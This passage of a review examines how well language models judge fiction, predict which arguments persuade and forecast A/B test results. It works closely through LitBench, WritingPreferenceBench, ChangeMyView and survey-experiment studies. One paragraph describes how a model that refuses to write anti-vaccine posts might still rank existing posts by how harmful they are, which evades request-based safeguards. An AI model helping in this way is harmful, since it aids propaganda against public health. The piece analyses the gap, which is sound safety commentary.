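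Sawicki and colleagues say the models surpassed non-expert judges. More exactly, the models came closer than those judges to the choices of magazine editors, whose taste differs from that of general readers. The tiers record little besides those choices. A poem may appear in a leading magazine partly because its author is well known, and a good poem may remain on a forum because nobody submitted it to a magazine. Lamb and colleagues also made the bottom tier unusually weak by picking only forum poems that had received no positive feedback.

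Most of the high correlation comes from recognising that bottom tier. Each set of 15 contained five poems from each tier, and a poem earned 15 points for first place, 14 for second and so on down to 1. A perfect judge would give the three tiers averages of 13, 8 and 3. Claude's averages were 11.65, 9.06 and 3.33. It placed the beginners' poems almost perfectly, but its gap between the two magazine tiers was only about half as large as a perfect judge's.

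It is possible to work out how far this skill alone would take a judge. Code the top, middle and bottom tiers as 1, 0 and −1. For each place in the final list of 90, multiply the code that belongs there by the code of the poem that the judge put there, then add up the results. A perfect list totals 60, and the correlation is the judge's total divided by 60. Suppose a judge puts all 30 beginners' poems last but guesses between the magazines. It earns 30 points from the bottom of the list and about 15 from the top, so

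correlation = (30 + 15) / 60 = 0.75

Claude's 0.87 is higher than 0.75, so it could distinguish the magazines to some extent. But a judge could reach 0.75 without knowing anything about what separates a good published poem from an excellent one.

Even the remaining skill is uncertain. The prompt told the models to list each poem's author and title, so the poets' names were apparently visible, and the models may have recognised established poets. Human panels that use the Consensual Assessment Technique, on which Sawicki and colleagues modelled their method, hide the creator's name for this reason. The models may also have recognised the poems themselves, since all of them had been in circulation since 2015 or earlier.

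The models also gave contradictory answers. Claude ranked the poems in one run by how different they were from other poems, and in another by how similar. A poem high on one list should be low on the other. But the leading magazine's poems came out ahead both times, averaging 10.8 points for difference and 11.2 for similarity, while the beginners' poems averaged about 4 on each. Claude seems to have ranked the poems by a general impression of quality, whichever criterion it was given.

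Tutone and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in early trials. When they asked for all eleven scores in one prompt, the scores were too closely correlated, so they switched to asking for one at a time. Separate scores for originality, style and emotion may therefore be one score repeated several times. A user can check for this by comparing the correlations among the model's scores with those among human ratings.

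### Training a judge on readers' votes

Language models can judge fiction off the shelf or after training on examples of what readers like. LitBench, a test that Fein and colleagues built from Reddit stories, is the main comparison of the two approaches.

Raw upvotes would have misled a judge trained on them, so Fein and colleagues filtered them heavily. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, whose ranking could be due to chance, and stories that were very short or very long. They then paired stories written for the same premise, keeping a pair only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the story with more votes had appeared later.

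Length remained a problem because a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing the longer story. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. The correction probably mattered a good deal. When they trained small models on larger collections, accuracy levelled off at 65% if they didn't match the pairs on posting time and at 70% if they didn't correct for length. The model trained without the length correction usually chose the longer story.

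The test pairs date from 2023 or later and the training pairs from before 2023, so a trained judge could not score well by remembering stories. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers 73% of the time, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini all scored about 70%. Two kinds of trained judge reached 78%. One is a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each story a separate score, and the other reads both stories and answers with a single letter. The trained judges had a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.46 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the five-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

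The trained judges were small open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but they beat far larger ones. They had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of examples of this audience's taste. To learn what this audience likes, Fein and colleagues trained a simple model on interpretable features of the stories. It correctly predicted the preferred story in 61% of the test pairs. Stories were more likely to win if they had protagonists who examine their own feelings, witty dialogue, or passages that comment on the story itself. They were less likely to win if they explained an invented world at length or kept a sustained focus on a first-person narrator. Some of these preferences reflect good writing, while others may just be what one forum enjoys.

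People will usually want to use such a judge on new stories, often written by a model. Fein and colleagues tested their Bradley–Terry judge on stories of this kind by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 for each of 40 premises. The judge picked the best and worst story for each premise, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers chose the story the judge had picked as best 56.4% of the time.

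The readers were comparing the pieces the judge ranked highest and lowest in a large batch, where they should have been most likely to agree with it, so 56.4% is a small effect. However, this figure counts individual readers' votes, while the 78% compares the judge with the pooled votes of many Reddit users. If the crowd workers disagreed with one another as much as the general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, even a perfect judge would have matched only about 64% of their votes. The trained judge's margin over chance, 6.4 points, would then be a little under half of the roughly 14 points a perfect judge would have reached.

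The best judge trained by Fein and colleagues had learned to compare stories by Reddit users, and that skill mostly failed to transfer to other writing. They tested it on five existing collections of writing preferences, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one collection and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing gives 50%.

Researchers already use judges of this kind to measure machine writing. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the LitBench pairs as one of its measures of creativity, and cites an agreement rate above 75%. That rate is for pairs of human-written stories. For model-written stories, the 56.4% from the crowd workers is a better guide. A rise in the judge's score could also partly reflect a shift towards Reddit's taste.

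### Pairs of competent machine-written texts

Reward models can look better than they are when one of the two texts contains an obvious mistake. *Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test designed to exclude such mistakes, so that the texts in each pair differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts but also advertisements and practical documents such as CVs.

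Twenty models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The test included only pairs of responses where the annotators clearly preferred one and the lengths did not differ too much.

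The control for length was loose. In the English pairs, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. A judge that favors longer texts could still agree with people more often as a result.

The headline result compares 52.7%, the average for four standard reward models across two languages, with 81.8%, the best model's result in one language. The standard models output only a score, while the best model is a reward model that reasons in writing first. The full results are more mixed.

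| Reward model | Reasons in writing first | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three reasoning models score about 65% on average, calculated in the same way as for the standard models. Without the best of them, the average is 58%, slightly below the score of RM-Mistral, which is not a reasoning model. AceMath was built to assess mathematics, so its low score on creative writing is weak evidence about reward models in general. The source may also contain a copying error. AceMath and Skywork Gemma have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which would almost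 never happen with two different models.

The 14 off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9%. The best in English was Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, at 68.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. These scores are low compared with the roughly 70% that comparable models reached on LitBench. The LitBench pairs were written by people of very different ability, and one text in each pair clearly won the vote. Here, both texts come from capable models and have passed a filter.

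The results for fiction alone are similar. On average, the judges agreed with people about 53% of the time on English fiction and 66% on Chinese fiction, and 13 of the 14 did better in Chinese. The Chinese pairs may have been easier because their rejected texts were weaker, with a median score of 1 ("formulaic"), against 2 ("competent") for the rejected English texts. Those medians cover all genres, though, so this explanation is uncertain for fiction.

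*Beyond Correctness* emphasises how unstable the judges are across genres. AceMath, for example, fell to 18.2% on Chinese poetry, while another reward model reached 81.8% there. Such swings look less dramatic once the percentages are turned back into counts. They imply only 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so the two models got 2 and 9 right. A coin would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, and with 21 models and eight genres in two languages, a few results that extreme are to be expected. English poetry had about 25 pairs and English scripts about 23. (One figure for the best model, 85.9% on English scripts, is impossible with 23 pairs, since 19 correct answers make 82.6% and 20 make 87.0%.)

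On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 off-the-shelf judges scored below 50%, so they tended to prefer the scripts that annotators had rejected. On the Chinese scripts, 13 of the 14 scored above 50%. This difference is too consistent to be noise in individual judges, and its cause is more likely to be something about the 23 English pairs than a general inability to judge scripts. The annotators' guidelines may have rewarded stage directions and sound effects, which a judge without the guidelines might not value.

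### Does it help a judge to write out its reasons?

Most of the apparent conflict between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench over written reasoning disappears on a closer look. In the LitBench paper, Fein and colleagues report that written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%. *Beyond Correctness*, the WritingPreferenceBench paper, argues that judging style and creativity may require such reasoning.

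The judge in LitBench learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which agrees with readers on only 70% of pairs. The drop may therefore come from copying a weaker judge rather than from reasoning itself. The judges that reasoned improved as the underlying models grew, and Fein and colleagues elsewhere report 74% as these judges' best result. The judges that answered with a single letter did about as well at 1.5 billion parameters as at larger sizes. A still larger model might close the gap, but the experiment did not test one.

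In LitBench, off-the-shelf models built to reason at length judged about as well as ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% against 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini scored 70.0% against 70.2% for GPT-4.1. All the off-the-shelf judges had to give a short explanation before their verdict, so LitBench doesn't show how they would do without one.

The evidence that reasoning helps on WritingPreferenceBench depends on one model, RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B. The other two RM-R1 models also reason before they answer, but they do much worse. All three were trained differently from the standard reward models, so we can't tell from the table what reasoning contributed. Among the off-the-shelf judges, *Beyond Correctness* itself found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy (a correlation of 0.08).

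Later tests of similar models have not produced another result near 81.8%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 44.7% for RRM-7B, another reasoning reward model, on WritingPreferenceBench, apparently on the Chinese pairs. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several public reward models on LitBench. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model scored 65.1%, below the 69.8% of UltraRM-13B, an older model that outputs only a score.

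Li and colleagues also come closest to a controlled experiment, because they trained the same starting model in several ways. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, wrote a critique of both texts and then chose one. Its agreement with LitBench readers changed as follows:

| Training method | Agreement on LitBench |
|---|---|
| None | 67.0% |
| Imitate critiques written by people | 63.8% |
| Reward a correct final verdict | 66.7% |
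| Reward a correct verdict and a critique that covers the points people would raise | 69.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferences between pairs | 69.3% |

Imitating critiques also made a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, less accurate, just as imitating someone else's reasons lowered accuracy in LitBench. The combined reward improved the model most. Rewarding only the verdict did little, perhaps because a judge choosing between two texts can be right by chance half the time, however bad its critique, so the training reinforces bad reasons along with good ones. Checking the critique as well added two to three points, but a simpler method did almost as well on Gemma. The critiques came from a general collection of comments on chatbot answers, so editors' critiques of fiction might help more.

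The evidence favours asking a judge trained on readers' choices for a verdict without reasoning, which is also cheaper. Reasoning seems to make too little difference to matter for an off-the-shelf judge, and a small trial can settle the question for a particular model. Written reasons can still help an editor check a verdict, as long as the editor doesn't take a persuasive explanation as a sign that the verdict is right.

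### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published tests of how well the leading models from the second half of the year judge fiction. The most recent results come from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (June 2026), which ran eight judge configurations on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

With a simple prompt, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time. The other recent models did somewhat better: 55.9% for Kimi-K2.6, 58.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59.1% for GLM-5.1. Qwen3-32B, a small model from 2025, scored highest, with 63.9% when its reasoning mode was on and 61.6% when it was off. The margin of error is about six points, so the exact order of the models means little, but none of the recent ones clearly improved on the better judges of 2025.

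Using a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement with people to 57.2% and changed the other models' agreement by less than 1.5 percentage points. Longer texts were not harder to judge, and some models did better on them.

Part of the problem was inconsistency. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 46% of them by choosing the same position both times. A judge that does this is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% on those pairs. If it contradicts itself on a share f of pairs and is right on a share a of the rest, then

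accuracy = 0.5f + a(1 − f)

Solving for a gives about 55% for GPT-5.2, so its consistent verdicts were hardly better than guesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts on 62% of pairs, but the same calculation gives about 72% for the rest. Its consistent verdicts were therefore somewhat informative, though they covered only about 100 pairs. Someone using such a judge could accept its consistent verdicts and send the other pairs to a person.

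General ability is a poor predictor of how well a model judges fiction. In this test, GPT-5.2 finished behind a much smaller and older model. Models have improved quickly at many other tasks, and the newest ones may do better at this one too, but anyone who wants to rely on a new model needs to test how well it judges fiction.

### Using a judge for fiction

As a starting estimate, a good off-the-shelf judge will agree with readers on about 70% of pairs of human-written stories when one story is clearly more popular. For two competent stories written by models, 50% to 65% is more realistic. Scores for single stories are less trustworthy than comparisons, especially when most scores are near the top of the scale.

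These rates are high enough for thinning out a large pile, but too low for picking a winner. Suppose 16 stories enter a knockout competition and the judge picks the better story in each match with probability p. The best story has to win four matches, which happens with probability p⁴. That is 28% for a judge with 73% accuracy and 13% for one with 60%, compared with 6% for a random draw. The real odds are somewhat better because some of the best story's opponents will be weak and easy to tell apart from it. A person should still read the finalists and a sample of the stories the judge rejected.

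Before testing for taste, it is worth checking that the judge can do the task at all. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes a check that shows the judge 180 pairs, each made up of a story and a ruined copy of it. A judge that often prefers the ruined copy can be ruled out without paying any human readers. The prompt should ask which story is "better", because that word worked in a pilot of the check and "creative" did not.

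A publisher or website with tens of thousands of its readers' choices should consider training a judge. Training took Fein and colleagues between three hours and a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, and their small models did nearly as well as the larger ones. Anyone who follows them should account for posting time and length as they did, or the judge will learn to reward whatever gets a story seen. They also need to remeasure the judge's accuracy if the submissions change from human to machine writing.

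Either kind of judge needs testing on the kind of work it will evaluate, with readers from the intended audience. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on measured accuracy is about seven percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a judge with 60% accuracy from random guessing, but reliably distinguishing 60% from 65% would take well over a thousand pairs.

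## Arguments and political messages: predicting what changes minds

Researchers can ask readers whether they liked a story, but with an argument they can also check whether it changed anyone's mind and whether a language model would have predicted the change. In the published tests, models forecast the average effects of very different messages well, sometimes as well as groups of experts. They do only slightly better than guessing when asked whether a particular reply changed a particular person's mind.

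### A strong argument and a persuasive one

A judge can assess the strength of an argument by reading it, because strength depends on evidence and logic. Whether the argument will change someone's mind also depends on who reads it, what they already believe and whether they have heard the point before. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) gives the example of a message from the Marijuana Policy Project, an American campaign group. The message cites polls, including one in which 66% of Americans supported legal marijuana. It gives no reason why legalisation would be good policy, so a strict marker would score it low, but it might still move voters who are reassured to find themselves in the majority.

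An experiment can settle the matter. Researchers choose at random who reads the message, ask everyone for their opinion, and calculate

treatment effect = average opinion of those who read it − average opinion of those who did not

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the message. Ratings of persuasiveness lack this safeguard, since people may call an argument convincing because they already agreed with it.

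Some researchers test whether the model itself is persuaded by an argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides, and other models decided the cases. Suttle and Lillis then measured how far the decisions depended on which model had argued each side. They want a legal judge to be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. That is a sensible standard for a court, but a campaign needs to know how voters will respond, and how easily a model is persuaded may not show how well it can predict that.

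### One reply and one reader

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes gives a delta (Δ) to the reply that changed it. The delta is better evidence of persuasion than an upvote because it comes from the person whose view changed.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (August 2026) used these deltas to test eight models. They selected replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and matched each with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post. This gave them 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Each model read a post and one reply, played the part of the poster, and answered whether the reply had changed its view.

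The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the models were right between 54% and 59% of the time.

Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. The table shows how often three of them recognised a successful reply and how often they wrongly accepted an unsuccessful one, calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.

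| Model | Role in the prompt | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Poster | 38% | 27% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Poster | 57% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Poster | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Observer | 24% | 17% | 53% |

The last row comes from a second version of the task, in which the model predicted as an outside observer whether the reply would change the poster's view. Gemini accepted about 80% of all replies when it played the poster and about 20% when it observed, but its accuracy barely changed. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. The number of times a model answers yes to "would this convince people?" therefore depends as much on the wording of the prompt as on the arguments.

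Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster gives in too easily because training has made it agreeable towards whoever addresses it. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. People tend to make the opposite mistake, thinking that persuasion works less well on themselves than on others.

Several features of the test probably lowered the scores. Some replies counted as failures did persuade the poster after a few more exchanges. Others may have made a good point that an earlier reply had already made. The models also judged each reply alone, so they had to decide where to draw the line between yes and no. Asking them which of two replies had earned the delta would have removed that problem. Most of the eight models were small or old by the time the study appeared, although GPT-5.5 was neither and scored only about five percentage points above GPT-4o-mini.

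More importantly, the study has no measure of human agreement, because each post has one author and no second person with the same opinion read the same replies. Suppose half the replies would each persuade 60% of the people who hold the view, and the other half would each persuade 40%. A forecaster who knew exactly which replies were in each half would predict success for the first half and failure for the second, and would be right 60% of the time. That accuracy gives a kappa of 0.20, barely above GPT-5.5's. If the replies differ more than this in persuasiveness, the model has more room to improve, but the study doesn't measure how much.

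Polling several models would not help much either, because they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. The same was true of the models that judged five-sentence stories.

### What moves people and what moves models

Chen and colleagues also looked for features of a reply that predict its success with people and with language models. They fitted a statistical model to each set of verdicts and reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to succeed.

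| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| New vocabulary | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite wording, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |

People and models both favoured long replies with links. They differed most clearly on novelty, which people rewarded and models penalised. The measure of novelty is crude. It is the share of distinct words across the post and the reply, excluding common ones such as "the", that appear in only one of the two texts. If a post has 40 such words, a reply has 60 and they share 20, then 60 of the 80 distinct words appear in only one text and the score is 0.75. A reply can score high by changing the subject, and one that uses the poster's own words to rebut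 them will score low however original it is.

The difference is also modest. If a reply has an even chance of success, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises the chance to about 53%, and one of 0.91 lowers it to about 48%. Still, it resembles the result of the short-story experiment by Ismayilzada and colleagues, where expert readers rated unusual content higher and model judges rated it lower. A campaign that let a model choose its arguments might get ones its opponents had already considered.

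Two other contrasts in the study are weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues write that models favour surface formatting, but the odds ratio for bullet points was slightly higher for people. Only the models' ratio was statistically significant, probably because it pooled the verdicts of eight models and so rested on far more data. Chen and colleagues also report that long posts made models much more resistant to persuasion than people. But every post in the set has as many successful replies as unsuccessful ones, so post length could hardly predict success with people in this data, even if it does on the forum as a whole.

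In the study, GPT-5.1 labelled each reply by whether it appealed to reason, emotion or credibility (the writer's own experience or an outside authority). Posters accepted 42% of the replies that appealed only to emotion, while the models accepted an average of 24%. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were of this kind, so the posters accepted about 25 and the models about 15. This suggests that models undervalue purely emotional appeals, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The evidence on credibility is firmer. The models accepted 66% of the roughly 900 replies that combined all three appeals, while the posters accepted 57%.

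### Forecasting the average effect of a message

Models are much better at predicting how a message will affect a population. The main evidence is a 2026 *Nature* study by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had registered all the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

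The forecasting method reruns the experiment with simulated people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, explains in a commentary on the study that GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical respondent, a message and a survey question, then estimated how that person would answer. Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated this for each version of the message, using a range of respondents who together resembled the American population. They averaged the answers for each version and subtracted one average from another, as the original researchers had done with real answers. The difference is the predicted treatment effect, which they compared with the real one.

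The predictions correlated strongly with the results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a nearly identical collection of 476 effects from 70 experiments.

Memorization of published findings does not explain GPT-4's result. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. In the published study, correlations also remained high for such studies, and for predictions from well-known open models.

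The sizes of the predicted effects were much less accurate than their order. According to Bickley, GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. Correlation does not reflect this kind of error. Suppose four messages move opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2.5 points. Predicting 2.5 for every message would reduce the average error to 1 point, but would not show which message was best.

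Overestimates of this size can make an experiment too small if researchers use them to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose two messages really differ by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). An experiment needs about 6,300 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A researcher who expects a difference of 0.1 will recruit a quarter as many people and have only about a 29% chance of detecting it. Researchers can correct for this by comparing past forecasts with known results and shrinking new forecasts accordingly, which in this case means roughly halving them.

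### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

GPT-4 predicted persuasion well in the most prominent forecasting study of 2026, but newer models predicted it badly on ChangeMyView. Differences between the two tasks can account for most of this apparent conflict.

One difference is that the experiments varied more than replies to the same post do. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and some treatments have much larger effects than others for reasons a well-read forecaster could guess. Telling people an important fact they did not know, for example, will usually move them more than rewording a familiar slogan. Replies to the same post are more alike, since they all argue against the same opinion and most rely on reasoning.

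A high correlation across experiments can hide a complete inability to choose within one. Imagine three experiments that each compare two messages:

| Experiment | Real effects (points) | Forecasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| B | 6 and 7 | 7 and 6 |
| C | 11 and 12 | 12 and 11 |

The forecasts have a correlation of 0.97 with the real effects, yet they rank the weaker message higher every time. More generally, if a share b of the variation in effects lies between experiments, a forecaster who knows only the average effect in each experiment will reach a correlation of √b. A share of 72% would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.85. The true share in the 70 experiments may be lower, and GPT-4 may have had some skill at ranking messages within them, but the overall correlation is not evidence of that skill.

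The megastudies in the *Nature* paper come closer to testing it. A megastudy is a very large experiment that tries many treatments for the same goal, such as persuading people to get vaccinated. Ashokkumar and colleagues used 15 of them, with 606 effects in total. That is about 40 effects per study, compared with about 7 in the main collection. GPT-4's correlations were lower for the megastudies, as one would expect if similar treatments are harder to tell apart. They were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so experts found the task harder as well.

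The other difference is that a delta records only one person's response. As with taste in prose, a model can learn a group's average response without being able to predict one member's. Models have trouble with individuals even when they have a lot of information about them. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. The models on ChangeMyView had less information, only what the poster had written.

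Groups within a population fall somewhere in between. Bickley notes that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. However, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents in ordinary opinion surveys tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A campaign that tailors messages to different groups therefore has reason to be wary when a model predicts sharply different reactions.

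### People are poor forecasters too

Even experienced professionals seem to have trouble choosing between similar messages. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, with two colleagues, tested this with 172 messages on 21 issues, including marijuana, student debt and border security. The messages came from real sources, such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

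Broockman, Kalla and colleagues first measured the effect of each message in an experiment with 23,167 people. The treatment group read messages on three issues, the control group read none, and both groups gave their opinions. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how effective the messages would be. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

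Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would change minds, Yale University reports. The public overestimated how much messages would move people, but once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue improved predictions.

Some of this failure may be due to noise in the measured effects. The experiment produced 67,215 answers, or at most about 390 readers per message, so the measured difference between two messages has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 standard deviations. If one message were truly better by 0.05 standard deviations, a forecaster who knew this would match the experiment's ranking only about three quarters of the time. A skilled forecaster would still score well above chance despite this noise, so noise cannot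 explain the whole result.

A model can be useful without being very good if the alternative is a consultant's intuition. But GPT-4's 0.85 and the practitioners' near-chance performance don't show that the model is far better, because the practitioners had to separate about eight messages on each issue, while much of GPT-4's score came from comparisons across unrelated experiments. On the same experiments, pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's.

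Pooling people's forecasts with a model's can do better still. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and those errors have a correlation of ρ, then

squared error of the average = squared error of one forecast × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors in human and model forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts cuts the squared error by a quarter. The benefit disappears as the correlation approaches 1. Bickley reports that the two kinds of forecast combined were more accurate in the *Nature* study than either alone, so their errors evidently differ enough for averaging to help.

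### Which models forecast best

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked two early models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the results. GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. This is only one experiment, but the gap between the two models shows that conclusions about what language models can forecast may quickly go out of date.

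The most recent test is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, October 2026). It tested models on forecasting 889 effects from 39 papers, using the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies. The results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended, so this test guards against models recalling the results more strictly than tests that use unpublished studies.

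The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, substantially lower than the error from predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers. Its average error was 0.093, and its root mean squared error was about 0.15. Both are higher than the median because most forecasts were close and a few were badly wrong.

Predictions with an average error of 0.054 are accurate enough to help decide whether a policy is worth trying. But that error is about as large as the gap between many pairs of similar messages, so the predictions alone would not support a choice between them. A model that overestimates both messages by the same amount can still rank them correctly, and average error does not measure how well a model ranks.

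Some evidence suggests that off-the-shelf models are not the best choice for simulating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a comparison by Binz and colleagues across three families of open models. The base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, predicted people's answers better than the assistants made from them. The drop in predictive ability was largest for models trained to reason at length.

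The comparison scored each model by the probability it gave to the answers people chose. That score penalizes a model for overestimating how much people's answers will agree, an error that assistant training may encourage. An assistant could make this error and still rank two messages correctly, so the result supports including a base model in a trial but doesn't justify rejecting assistants outright.

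Another option is to train models on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained open models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies new to it, their best model, with 14 billion parameters, came 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. As with fiction, a small model can improve a great deal by learning from the right people's responses. But a model that matches the distribution of answers may not predict how a message shifts it, so a campaign would still need to test the model on treatment effects.

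### Shortlisting messages for an experiment

Kalla recommends that practitioners run survey experiments instead of trusting their instincts. Testing each message takes 6,300 people, which makes it too expensive for a campaign to test every draft. A model can help the campaign choose which drafts to test.

How much a language model helps in choosing a message depends on the correlation between its forecasts and the real effects of messages on the same issue. If forecasts and effects both follow a bell curve, picking the message with the highest forecast achieves, on average, a share of the possible gain over a random choice equal to that correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen message would beat a random one by 30% as much as the best message would.

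A weak forecast is more useful for shortlisting. Suppose a campaign has 20 drafts and can afford to test five. At the same correlation of 0.3, the best draft would make the shortlist a little under half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the campaign drew the five at random. The campaign would then run the experiment and choose among the five using people's real responses.

People can also use the same method to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. Safeguards that detect only requests to write propaganda would miss this use.

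Before relying on a model's forecasts, a campaign should estimate how well they correlate with the results of its own past experiments. It should calculate the correlation separately within each issue so that differences between issues do not inflate it. The forecasting prompt should describe the audience and ask for a number on the same scale as the survey, because a yes-or-no answer depends too heavily on the role the model is playing. The campaign should also test a few drafts that the model ranked low, especially emotional appeals and unfamiliar arguments, because otherwise it would never find out which good messages the model tends to rank low.

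## Advertisements and headlines: predicting what people click or buy

A website can test a message by watching what visitors do, whereas a political campaign asks people for their opinion afterwards. In an A/B test, software shows each visitor a randomly chosen version of a headline, page or advertisement and counts how many people click, sign up or buy. Off-the-shelf language models mostly predict the results of these tests only somewhat better than chance. Small models trained on past results do much better, but they have been evaluated on material much like their training data.

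### Why clicks are a harder standard than ratings

Ratings of headlines, like ratings of stories, can differ from what readers actually do. Many readers dislike clickbait but click on it anyway, so a model that has learned which headlines people praise may mispredict which ones they open.

The differences between versions are also small. If 1% of visitors click on an advertisement, a better version might raise that to 1.1%. A test needs about 160,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. As with political messages, few advertisers can afford a test that large for every draft.

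### The Upworthy archive

Much of the research relies on one collection of A/B tests from Upworthy, an American website that tested several headlines or images for each article before choosing one. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes the archive, which covers 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. In one test, the headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, while a headline for the same article that named Yoko Ono got 34 from 2,734.

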